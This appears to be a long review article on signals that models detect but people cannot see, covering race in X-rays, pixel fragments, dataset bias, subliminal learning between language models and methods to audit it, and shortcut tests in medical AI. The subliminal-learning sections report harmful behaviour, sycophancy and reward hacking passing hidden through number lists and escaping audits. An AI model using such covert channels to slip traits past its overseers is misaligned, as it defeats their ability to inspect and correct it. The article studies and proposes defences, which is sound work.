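*Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods* (Konate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2025) applied eight heatmap methods to networks that predict race from chest X-rays. If a heatmap is good, the network should recognise race from the marked area alone and get it wrong when that area is removed. When the marked area covered 30% of the image, only the RISE method met both conditions.

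This suggests the signal may be somewhat more concentrated than the earlier covering test implied. But 30% of an X-ray is a large area, and the location alone doesn't tell a radiologist what to look for. Konate and colleagues also advise caution, because there is no known correct answer to check the heatmaps against.

*An investigation into the causes of race bias* predicted race very accurately from single magnetic resonance images of the heart. Heatmaps mostly marked areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images, and fell when they cropped the images closely around the heart. Radiologists can see fat under the skin, so part of this signal may be subtle rather than imperceptible. Someone would still have to find out which property of the fat matters, such as its thickness or brightness,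 and then test whether radiologists can use it.

#### Changing the images before training

Sutariya and Petersen tried to weaken the signal without identifying it. They altered the images by blacking out everything outside the lungs and a margin around them (masking), cutting them down to a rectangle around the lungs (cropping), or evening out the contrast within small tiles. They then trained networks to diagnose disease from the altered images, froze the networks, and trained a small extra component to predict race from what the networks had learned. The table gives average AUCs, and the external columns show results on a collection the networks hadn't trained on.

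| Images | Race, original collection | Race, external | Diagnosis, external |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Contrast adjustment | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which made race slightly harder to predict in the external collection and hardly affected diagnosis. This benefit didn't appear in the original collection. Masking had a larger effect but also made diagnosis worse. Contrast adjustment changes the distribution of shades, so it is interesting, given the grey-level results, that it made no difference.

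All the race scores in this experiment are far below 0.97, but unlike that figure, they measure how much information about race a network retains after learning to diagnose disease. In the preprint by Banerjee and colleagues, a similar test gave 0.80–0.86. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal views and one X-ray per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped the images during training. These choices may explain much of the gap between the two studies' scores, although the studies also differed in other ways, such as the racial groups they included. The scores don't show whether the diagnosis depends on the retained information.

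These studies make parts of the signal measurable, but none makes race perceptible in the sense used here, where trained people can recognise it in individual X-rays. Measuring the signal is still useful, because a hospital can standardise views or crop images even if nobody can see it. To test perception directly, researchers would teach radiologists the known cues, such as grey levels, and then have them classify new X-rays.

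### Pixel fragments in ordinary photographs

Medical images are unfamiliar to most people, but ordinary photographs can also contain signals that viewers miss. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of a picture that a network needs. They call a set of pixels $S$ sufficient if

$$f_c(x_S)\ge\tau$$

where $x_S$ is the picture with all other pixels replaced by an average value, $f_c$ is the network's confidence in class $c$, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 99%. To find such a set, a program repeatedly removes the pixel that matters least to the network's confidence.

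On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough on average for 99% confidence. Each picture has 1,024 pixels, so 5% is about 51, often scattered across the frame. The team then kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every picture and tested both networks and people on what remained. The table shows the results for one type of network.

| Pictures shown | Network trained on whole pictures | New network trained on the same kind of fragment | People |
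|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 95.2% | – | About 94% |
| 5% chosen by the program | 94.8% | 95.0% | 19.2% |
| 5% chosen at random | 10.1% | 51.3% | – |

People did better than the 10% expected from guessing, probably because of colour. Blue pixels, for example, suggest sky or sea, and therefore an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. But only four people took part, and unlike the new networks, they had no training examples of fragments, so they might well have improved with practice.

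Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns from the photographs, because new networks could learn from them. But the program chose the pixels using a network that had processed the whole picture, so the choice may encode that network's prediction. A new network could then learn from the arrangement of the surviving pixels instead of from patterns in the photographs.

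Another result makes this more plausible. A second network of the same type, trained on whole pictures from a different random start, classified the first network's fragments with only 25.8% accuracy. The random fragments avoid the problem because no network chose them, and new networks still classified about half of them correctly, so a few dozen arbitrary pixels carry a good deal of information. It is unclear how much of the 95% comes from the photographs and how much from the selection.

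Fragments from larger photographs are sometimes easier to interpret. On ImageNet, a standard network needed about 9% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. These pixels included bamboo for a giant panda, and the edge of the plate and the table around it for a pizza. A person who compares such a fragment with the full picture can name the cue. For traffic lights and street signs, the sufficient pixels were in the sky. A person can identify that region as sky, but that doesn't explain why this patch of sky should indicate a traffic light.

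Using a network that resists tiny deliberate changes to a picture may help, as it did in the Salient ImageNet study, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will recognise what the network uses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues, connects those changes with predictive patterns that people can't see, and suggests that resistant networks rely on more meaningful ones. But Carter and colleagues found that the one resistant network they tested, too, gave confident answers to fragments that made no sense to people.

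### Recognising where a picture came from

*Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on several collections of object photographs. Researchers cut a small, apparently blank patch of background from each picture and trained networks to name the object from the patch alone. The networks did better than chance on every collection, though a person saw nothing useful in the patches. The effect was stronger for pictures taken under controlled conditions than for those gathered from the web. This would make sense if the controlled pictures of each object were taken in a separate session, with slightly different lighting or settings.

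*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) tested a network on the related task of identifying which of three large collections a photograph came from. The network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The researchers gave the same task to 20 volunteers, who could study training examples first and had no time limit for classifying 100 new pictures. The volunteers did better than chance but far worse than the network.

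The volunteers also explained how they had chosen. Some had noticed, for example, that pictures in one collection often had white backgrounds, so part of the signal is visible to people who haven't been told what to look for. The volunteers evidently missed much of what the network used, but that could include differences in subject matter that are visible in principle and too slight to notice across a few hundred pictures. The experiment doesn't distinguish these differences from imperceptible traces, such as those of cameras and compression that Ramos and colleagues found.

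Nine of the volunteers estimated how well a network would do. Two estimated 60%, six estimated 80% and one estimated 90%. They seem to have understood that a network could detect more than they could, but that doesn't mean they knew what it detected.

Researchers now use the same test in other fields. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) mentions studies of licence plates, text and 15 public collections of brain scans. For chest X-rays, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network could tell four public collections apart almost perfectly. The example images all contain printed text, so some of the signal may be text that anyone can see.

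Recognising the source can become a shortcut when a project combines collections. The grey-level study by Burns and colleagues is a possible example. Among the Black and White patients' images in its largest public collection, about 81% are from White patients, compared with about 55% in the rest of the data. By the paper's counts, that collection supplied 73% of all White patients' images and 45% of all Black patients' images. A program that recognised only this one source, and knew nothing else about the image, would therefore reach an AUC of

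$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(0.73-0.45)=0.64$$

The best tree method scored 0.62 on the public collection, 0.67 on the other data and 0.70 on everything together. We would expect the combined score to be the highest if the program was partly recognising the source, although more training data could also have raised it. The main result of Gichoya and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, because each of their chest X-ray networks was trained on a single collection.

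### Where noticing, naming and judging fail

Electrocardiograms are harder to inspect than any of these pictures. They are sets of voltage traces, and a lay viewer has no everyday words for their features beyond "spike" or "wave", so finding a spurious attribute by eye would take a specialist. Even a specialist may not be enough, since cardiologists generally couldn't see the patterns of the mortality network described earlier. This is more direct evidence of an imperceptible signal than researchers have for race in X-rays, because cardiologists tried to see the patterns.

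The table shows which parts of recognition by eye still work in each case.

| Signal | Noticing by eye | Naming | Judging relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race in X-rays | Apparently fails | Works for the category, fails for the visual cue | Possible for the category, not for the cue |
| Pixel fragments | Mostly fails | Works for a few, such as bamboo | Possible only for those |
| Source of a photograph | Works in part | Works for the source and a few cues | Easy, because the source isn't part of the task |
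| Risk of death in heart recordings | Fails | Fails | Fails without further medical evidence |

Race is the most complicated of these because the category is different from the cue that carries it. A doctor can say that a patient's race shouldn't decide whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, but nobody can decide whether to remove the cue from a model without knowing what it is. If the cue were bone density, for example, it would be irrelevant to pneumonia but relevant to the risk of a fracture, so removing it from every model could do harm.

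A program can detect race in X-rays and the source of a photograph because someone has recorded those attributes. Hospitals had asked patients their race, so researchers could train a network to predict it and discover that the X-rays contained that information. The heart recordings came with a record of who had died, but that is the outcome to be predicted and doesn't describe the signal. If hospitals had never recorded race, the X-rays would still have contained the same information, but neither the radiologists nor the heatmaps would have given anyone a reason to look for it.

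## Can text carry a signal that no reader can find?

Text can carry a signal that no reader can find, at least when one language model learns from text that another has written. A reader can see every digit in a list of numbers, unlike the faint shades of an X-ray, but can't tell what a model will learn from them.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated this with the following experiment:

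1. They gave a language model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and discarded any answer that didn't fit a strict format.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, which means they trained it further. This copy, the student, never received the instruction about owls.
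4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The work appeared in the journal *Nature* in April 2026. According to a press release, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code. Students of a teacher that gave harmful answers began to give harmful answers too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

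Cloud and colleagues looked through many examples of the data themselves and saw no sign of the traits. They also asked language models to classify the data and tried in-context learning, which means putting examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them. Neither method was reliable. According to Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, even hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt weren't enough. The evidence about human readers is informal, since Cloud and colleagues didn't run a scored test like the one with the cardiologists, but it is hard to imagine what a reader would look for.

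### Why the student acquires the trait

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error. Cloud and colleagues prove that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it.

A toy model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, shows the idea. The teacher and student start as identical copies of this model, with both weights at zero. The preference for owls is $w_1$, and the score for the number 87 is $w_1+w_2$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its $w_1$ to 1, which also raises its score for 87 to 1. The student is trained only to match that score. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally to 0.5, so its preference for owls ends up half as strong as the teacher's. If the student were instead a different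 model whose score for 87 was $w_2-w_1$, training it to match the same score would lower its $w_1$ to −0.5, and its preference for owls would fall.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, works through the general case. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta\theta$. With squared error, the student's first step points along $J^\top J\,\Delta\theta$, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

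$$\Delta\theta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta\theta=\|J\,\Delta\theta\|^2\ge 0$$

This can't be negative, whatever inputs the student trains on. Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network had extra outputs that played no part in the teacher's training. A student trained only to match those outputs on images of random noise could then classify digits well above chance.

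The theorem doesn't fully explain the owl experiment. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem covers a single step and doesn't guarantee the same result for later steps. The theorem also concerns teachers whose weights have changed, while a teacher that has only been given a prompt still has its original weights.

### Different base models

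In the original experiments, lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also affected each other, probably because both came from the same earlier version. These results suggested that the signal depends on quirks of a particular model and has no meaning that any reader could learn.

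Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the trait can pass between models that don't share a base model, but usually much more weakly. They counted the students whose preference for the animal was stronger than every control student's. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students with the same base as their teacher passed this test, and the median gain among those was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their original training data, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

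To find what in the lists carries the signal, Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher began a list with each number, then made new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in the Pythia models and 5–36% in the OLMo models. In earlier studies of chat models, similar changes had removed most of the effect.

In some models, then, much of the signal is how often each number occurs, which a program can count. But a reader who learns that 87 is unusually common cannot tell from this that the signal has to do with owls. The shades of grey in X-rays posed the same problem.

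### How this differs from a spurious attribute

In Waterbirds, the background varies from picture to picture and predicts the label. The lists of numbers have no class label for the teacher's preference to predict, and the preference influences every list. So an algorithm has no rare groups to find and no misclassified examples to compare with the rest.

The effect also appears in a different task from the one in the training data. Testing the student on held-out lists doesn't reveal it, because a student that imitates the teacher's lists perfectly gets a perfect score. Reading the lists doesn't help either, because they contain nothing a person could recognise, such as the pronouns in the biographies of nurses and professors.

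Judging whether a trait is spurious is much easier than noticing and naming it. Once someone knows that a dataset teaches a love of owls, it is obvious that this has nothing to do with continuing a list of numbers.

### SALVE: searching for the teacher's prompt

If a prompt gave the teacher its trait, that prompt should explain the teacher's answers better than any other. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use this idea in a method called SALVE. They score a candidate prompt $s$ by how badly the original model, given that prompt, predicts the teacher's answers. If $s^*$ is the true prompt and $x$ a request for numbers, the expected score is

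$$L(s)=\mathbb E_x\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\big)+\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)$$

The first term is the randomness in the teacher's answers, which is the same for every candidate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions under the true prompt and those under the candidate. It is never negative, and is zero when the candidate is the true prompt. Hu and colleagues adapt an earlier mathematical result to show that, under mild conditions, two different prompts never give exactly the same predictions. The true prompt is therefore the only one with the lowest score.

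Suppose the model starts a list with an even number 30% of the time under the owl prompt and 20% of the time with no prompt. The average score for that first choice is 0.611 with the owl prompt and 0.639 with no prompt. This small gap adds up over thousands of lists.

This argument assumes unlimited data. In a real dataset, two similar prompts could score almost the same, and nobody can try every possible prompt. SALVE therefore looks for an approximate answer:

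1. It replaces the words of the system prompt with adjustable numbers, called a soft prompt, and tunes them until the original model predicts the teacher's answers well.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. It builds up the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

The researchers tested it on datasets for four animals, with five runs each. The last column shows how often the model named the animal as its favourite when given the recovered prompt.

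| Prompt | Prompts that named the animal | Score (lower is better) | Model named the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | – | 0.410 | 98% |
| No prompt | – | 0.523 | 4% |
| SALVE | 18 of 20 | 0.437 | 88% |
| LARGO | 7 of 20 | 0.449 | 38% |
| GBDA | 0 of 20 | 0.452 | 9% |
| OPRO | 0 of 20 | 0.551 | 9% |

LARGO is the earlier method that SALVE builds on. None of seven other methods, including OPRO and GBDA, named the animal in any run. In OPRO, a language model reads examples and suggests prompts, and it produced descriptions such as a strict solver of number puzzles. GBDA adjusts the words directly, and its prompts were gibberish but predicted the data almost as well as LARGO's. A prompt can therefore capture part of the signal even if a person can learn nothing from it.

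SALVE also recovered traits from datasets that had barely changed the students trained on them, so it can detect a signal that testing the student would miss. When the researchers mixed the lists with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same point as students began to prefer it.

The search was much less reliable when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector (a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity) instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search's candidates included a text that named the animal, but it selected a different text. Hu and colleagues think a single prompt may capture only the most prominent effects of a dataset.

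The recovered text can also contain made-up details. In one test, the researchers selected examples that teach flattery from real preference data (pairs of better and worse answers). One recovered prompt contained an instruction to give only compliments, along with a claim that the speaker was "very judgmental about carbs". A reader who didn't know what the examples taught would have to decide which part reflected the data. On randomly selected preference data, SALVE almost always returned generic prompts, which suggests that false alarms are uncommon.

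### STIFLE: looking for what every dataset teaches

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares several datasets from one teacher. Its method, STIFLE, fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each dataset and records the change in its weights. The useful skills should vary between datasets, because code and news summaries require different ones, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in much the same way each time.

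Suppose there are only two directions in which the weights can change, one for the trait and one for a capability, and four datasets change them as follows:

| | Trait | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.9 | 3 |
| Dataset B | 0.9 | 7 |
| Dataset C | 1.1 | 3 |
| Dataset D | 1.1 | 7 |
| Mean | 1 | 5 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Mean divided by variance | 100 | 1.25 |

The mean change, (1, 5), points mostly at the capability. The trait accounts for 1/26 of its squared length, or about 4%. Dividing each mean by its variance gives (100, 1.25), which points almost wholly at the trait, less than one degree away from it. With many directions that may vary together, the calculation becomes

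$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|}$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the mean change and $S$ is the covariance matrix across datasets. In the example, $S$ has 0.01 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Egan and colleagues prove that this direction is close to the trait under three main assumptions. The trait must be much more consistent across datasets than any capability, the tasks must not require the trait, and the tasks must vary enough that their individual effects cancel out. They measure inconsistency as the variance divided by the squared mean, which in the example is 0.01 for the trait and 0.16 for the capability. The share of the result that points away from the trait is then at most about (0.01/0.16)², or 0.4%.

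They tested the method on Qwen2.5 with animal preferences and ten tasks, including number lists, code, mathematical reasoning and news summaries. They computed the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the weight change for the tenth. The animal preference disappeared while performance on the task was preserved, so the direction evidently captured the trait.

A direction in weight space has no label saying what it represents, so the researchers exaggerated it in a test copy of the model and read the answers. The model mentioned the animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, until the text became incoherent. They measured this by counting mentions of the animal, which they already knew to look for. Someone who didn't know this would probably notice an owl in an answer about France, but a slight political slant might be much easier to miss.

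STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening tool. If every dataset asked for short answers, a habit of brevity might be as consistent as a hidden preference. The researchers also used the same prompt to create the trait in every task, which probably made it more uniform than an accidental trait would be.

### Reading the trained student

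Someone who already has the trained student can search for the trait in its weights. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, call their method a weight lens. For each word $w$ on a list, they find the direction $\hat\tau_w$ that represents it inside the original model, then measure how strongly the changes to the weights, $\Delta W_m$, write along that direction:

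$$s(w)=\sum_m\big\|\hat\tau_w^\top\,\Delta W_m\big\|^2$$

The sum covers the weight matrices that write to the model's residual stream. Among 12,688 English words, the trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the other six, a closely related word ranked first, "kitten" for the cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student.

The lens ranks some word first even for a student with no trait, so the researchers compared each student's scores with those of ten students of neutral teachers. This separated students with and without a trait almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.998. They also compared the lens with asking the student directly. From a list of 30 possible answers, the lens ranked the trait first for 25 students, while ranking the answers by the student's own probabilities put it first for 17 at best.

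The names may be less precise than they look, because a student sometimes seems to learn the topic without the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on lists from a teacher that had been told to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. With the colour crimson, however, students of the loving and hating teachers answered very differently.

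*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the trained and original models' predictions rather than their weights. For a student model with a preference for cats, the words that stood out included "kitten", "pet" and "furry". Both methods recover the trait without examining the number lists, but they require training a model on the suspect data first.

### Activations and gradients before training

It would be better to find the trait before training anything. Hadley and Gultepe tried to do this using the original model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. They averaged the activations over 512 lists of numbers from a biased teacher and over 512 ordinary lists, then compared the difference between the two averages with the direction that represents the teacher's animal. The activations gave no usable evidence of the trait in these lists, since the difference did not correlate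 with that direction and was not associated with any animal-related words.

They also examined gradients, which show how each example would push the model during training. For teachers biased with a steering vector, the gradients partly lined up with the correct animal, more clearly in one of the two models than in the other. For teachers biased with a prompt, they found nothing. The researchers say they would have been unlikely to identify even the partial signal if they hadn't already had a list of possible animals and their directions.

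Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, had more success with activations. They averaged a model's activations over a dataset it had not yet been trained on, then added that average to its activations while it answered questions. They used the answers to predict how the model would behave after training. People and language models had checked the data and found no link to the trait. The table shows how often one model named each favourite.

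| Trait | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close, but the one for Reagan is far too low and the one for New York is in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also lowered the New York figure, to 0.8%, so the hidden trait probably didn't cause the fall. The researchers tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, which makes the method look more accurate than it would be in practice. The two studies used different models and data, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But Wang and colleagues also had to know which favourites to ask about.

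Data attribution has the same limitation. It estimates how much each part of the training data contributes to a chosen behaviour, such as answering "dog", so an auditor who didn't suspect dogs wouldn't know to trace that behaviour. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, found that in one model, the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) produced the same preference for dogs as the whole dataset. The ranking worked less well for elephants, and scoring whole lists instead of tokens was unreliable across models.

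### What an auditor would need

These methods require different kinds of access, but all need the model's weights, so an outsider couldn't apply them to a model like GPT-4.1, whose weights are private.

| Method | Needs | Works without a guess at the trait |
|---|---|---|
| SALVE | The dataset and the original model | Yes |
| STIFLE | Several varied datasets from one teacher, and the original model | Yes |
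| Weight lens | The trained student, the original model and a list of words | Yes, if the trait's name is on the list |
| Gradient comparison | The dataset, the original model and a direction for each candidate trait | No |
| Data attribution | The dataset, a trained model and questions about the trait | No |

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on datasets deliberately built to carry a trait. Most of the evidence for the other methods also comes from such datasets, and from preferences that a single word can describe. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that, as well as preferences, a new ability and a tendency to hack in a simulated task can pass to a student, though the effect was sensitive to the exact setup.

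Such behaviours may be harder to find because no single word becomes more likely. Madl studied sycophancy, agreeing with whatever the user says, and found that it passed to students and went undetected by four kinds of audit in two model families. He also tested a check, run before training, that compares the direction of the student's first update with the change in the teacher's weights. The check predicted transfer very well in the small digit network, but none of the advance checks he tried, including this one, was reliable for the traits he studied in language models.

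## How can a hidden attribute be tested for without seeing it?

Researchers can test for an attribute that nobody can see by using other evidence, such as hospital records, data from a second hospital or a comparison between models. The results need careful interpretation, because a network's internal numbers can contain information about an attribute even when the network's answers don't depend on it.

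### Encoded information and used information

Gichoya and colleagues also predicted race by training a new final layer on frozen disease-detection networks, and warned that such networks might use race in their diagnoses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, ran the same test on networks with very different training histories. The table gives the AUC for telling each racial group from the other two in one large collection.

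| What the frozen network had learned | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday objects, from ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained to recognize everyday objects had never processed an X-ray, so it can't have learned to detect race in one. Its features predicted race just as well as those of the disease networks.

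A small example shows how a network can encode race without using it. Suppose the final layer receives two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which vary independently and by the same amount. The disease score is $h_1+h_2$, and $h_1-h_2$ happens to indicate race. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_1+h_2,\;h_1-h_2)=\mathrm{Var}(h_1)-\mathrm{Var}(h_2)=0$$

A new layer can predict race by computing $h_1-h_2$, but the disease score is unrelated to race. If the score were $h_1$ alone, it would vary with race.

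A negative result is more informative than a positive one. The disease score is a weighted sum of the network's features, so if it varied with race, a new layer could copy that score and predict race better than chance. Glocker and colleagues therefore treat a positive result as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network uses race.

Their own search for signs that the disease networks used race was inconclusive. They trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together, and found that disease and race mostly varied along different directions in its features. But the disease networks detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in 72% of affected Black patients, compared with 78% of White and 80% of Asian patients, even after they balanced the test data for race, age and disease rates. They found no strong evidence that race caused this gap, but they warn that a weak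 effect could be missing from their plots.

### Screening the records

Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, screen a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. They go through the attributes that someone has recorded, such as the hospital or the equipment, and compute two scores for each. The first is utility, the amount that the attribute $A$ reveals about the label $Y$:

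$$\mathrm{MI}(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty, measured in bits. The other score is detectability. The researchers train networks to predict the attribute from the images, arranged so that each image gets its prediction $\hat A$ from a network that didn't train on it. They then compute

$$\mathrm{CMI}(\hat A;A\mid Y)=H(\hat A\mid Y)-H(\hat A\mid A,Y)$$

This is how much the prediction reveals about the attribute among images that share a label.

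Suppose half of a collection of skin photographs show malignant lesions and the other half benign ones. One camera took 80% of the malignant pictures and 20% of the benign ones, and a second camera took the rest. The utility of the camera is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. A network that recognises cancer perfectly but can't tell the cameras apart can still name the right camera 80% of the time by answering "first camera" for every malignant picture and "second camera" for every benign one. The detectability is zero because the network's answer never changes within either class, so the 80% accuracy is not evidence that the camera leaves a trace. If the network recognised the camera perfectly, the detectability would be 0.72 bits.

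Pavlak and colleagues tested this by giving images random tags that correlated with malignancy but leaving the pictures unchanged, so there was no visible or hidden attribute to detect. Networks predicted the tags well above chance when the correlation was reasonably strong, but the confidence intervals for detectability always included zero. They also added real noise to images and reduced it to levels that people can't perceive. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, detectability was 0.997 on a version of the score with a maximum of 1. When the standard deviation was 0.01, detectability fell to 0.05, but the statistical test still identified the noise as detectable. At 0.001, the test did not detect the noise, and the networks' predictions were close to chance.

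The method detected 32 of the 36 combinations of artefact and correlation in a broader test. The four it missed all involved light image compression, which hardly affected the accuracy of models trained on it.

They then screened HAM10000, a widely used collection of skin-lesion photographs from two sites. Every recorded attribute they checked was detectable. The source of the photograph caused the most concern, followed by skin type, rulers and ink marks. They knew of no earlier report of the source problem. People can see rulers and ink, but someone looking at a single photograph would probably not guess that its source matters.

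The researchers left age, sex and the lesion's position on the body out of this ranking because those are clinically relevant, so a person still had to judge which attributes were spurious. The method considers attributes one at a time and can't score one that nobody recorded. A high score shows only that a model could use the attribute.

### Turning the encoding up and down

To find out whether a model's behaviour depends on an attribute, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, change how strongly the model encodes it. Their main example is age, which is difficult because age often has a real connection with disease. They count its influence as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The test works as follows:

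1. Add a second output to the disease model that predicts the patient's age.
2. Multiply the training signal from this output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one weakens the encoding.
3. Freeze each trained model and fit a new layer to predict age. The smaller its error in years, the more strongly the model encodes age.
4. Measure how unfair each model is, and check whether unfairness rises with the strength of the encoding.

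For the last step they fit two curves. One shows how the chance of a correct positive answer changes with age among patients who have the condition, and the other shows how the chance of a false alarm changes among patients who don't. With slopes $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$, the unfairness score is

$$s=\tfrac12\big(|\beta_+|+|\beta_-|\big)$$

Over ten years of age, performance changes by a factor of roughly $e^{10s}$.

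Brown and colleagues trained 125 models for each chest X-ray experiment, with five random starts for each of 25 factors. For effusion, they also made one dataset with a larger age gap between patients with and without the condition, and one with almost no gap. In the table, a positive correlation means that models with stronger encoding were less fair.

| Condition | Attribute | Correlation | Statistically significant |
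|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data (3-year age gap) | Age | 0.22 | Yes |
| Effusion, 11-year age gap | Age | 0.67 | Yes |
| Effusion, balanced ages | Age | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | No |

The effusion results follow the size of the planted gap, which is good evidence that the test works. They also confirm that how strongly a model encodes age is a poor guide to how much its performance varies with age. Among models that encoded age about equally strongly, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the data with the large gap. Some of the enlarged-heart models that encoded race less were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

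The acne result is harder to interpret. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance varied by up to 53% per decade. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut probably isn't the main cause of this variation, and suggest other explanations, such as acne looking different in older people. But the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 they count as a shortcut for effusion, so the two results may not really differ.

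The test requires a record of the attribute for each patient and enough computing power to train many models. It can mislead if the training signal barely changes the encoding or if some patient groups are very small. It shows only whether a shortcut is present in a family of models, not how much harm the shortcut does.

### Covering the part that should matter

Masking requires no record of the attribute, but someone has to know which part of the image is relevant to the task. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used 93,203 chest X-rays with computer-drawn outlines of the lungs. They trained networks on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out and on images of the lungs alone. In some versions they hid the lungs' outline too, by covering a rectangle around them.

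With the rectangle covered, networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60, so those three facts don't fully explain the result. For all five conditions in the study, the networks trained on full images also did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone. However, blacked-out images are unlike anything those networks had trained on.

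Some of this information could be medically legitimate, since signs such as an enlarged heart can show outside the lungs. To check, the team asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read a sample of the images. The images without lungs included 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. This was only one reader, but the result suggests that the networks were using something doctors don't.

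Masking can't detect a shortcut inside the relevant region. Sourget and colleagues also studied photographs of the back of the eye, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks performed near chance with the disc covered (AUC 0.58 with an exact mask and 0.44 with a rectangle) and reached 0.78 with the disc alone, as expected if they rely on the disc. The team then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma, making its size a shortcut. The AUC of the networks trained on discs alone rose to 1.0.

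These networks were evidently responding to the size of the visible area. Doctors compare the size of the hollow in the disc with the size of the whole disc, and a large disc isn't in itself a sign of glaucoma. The cut-outs may have exaggerated the problem, because tracing each disc exactly makes its size very easy to detect.

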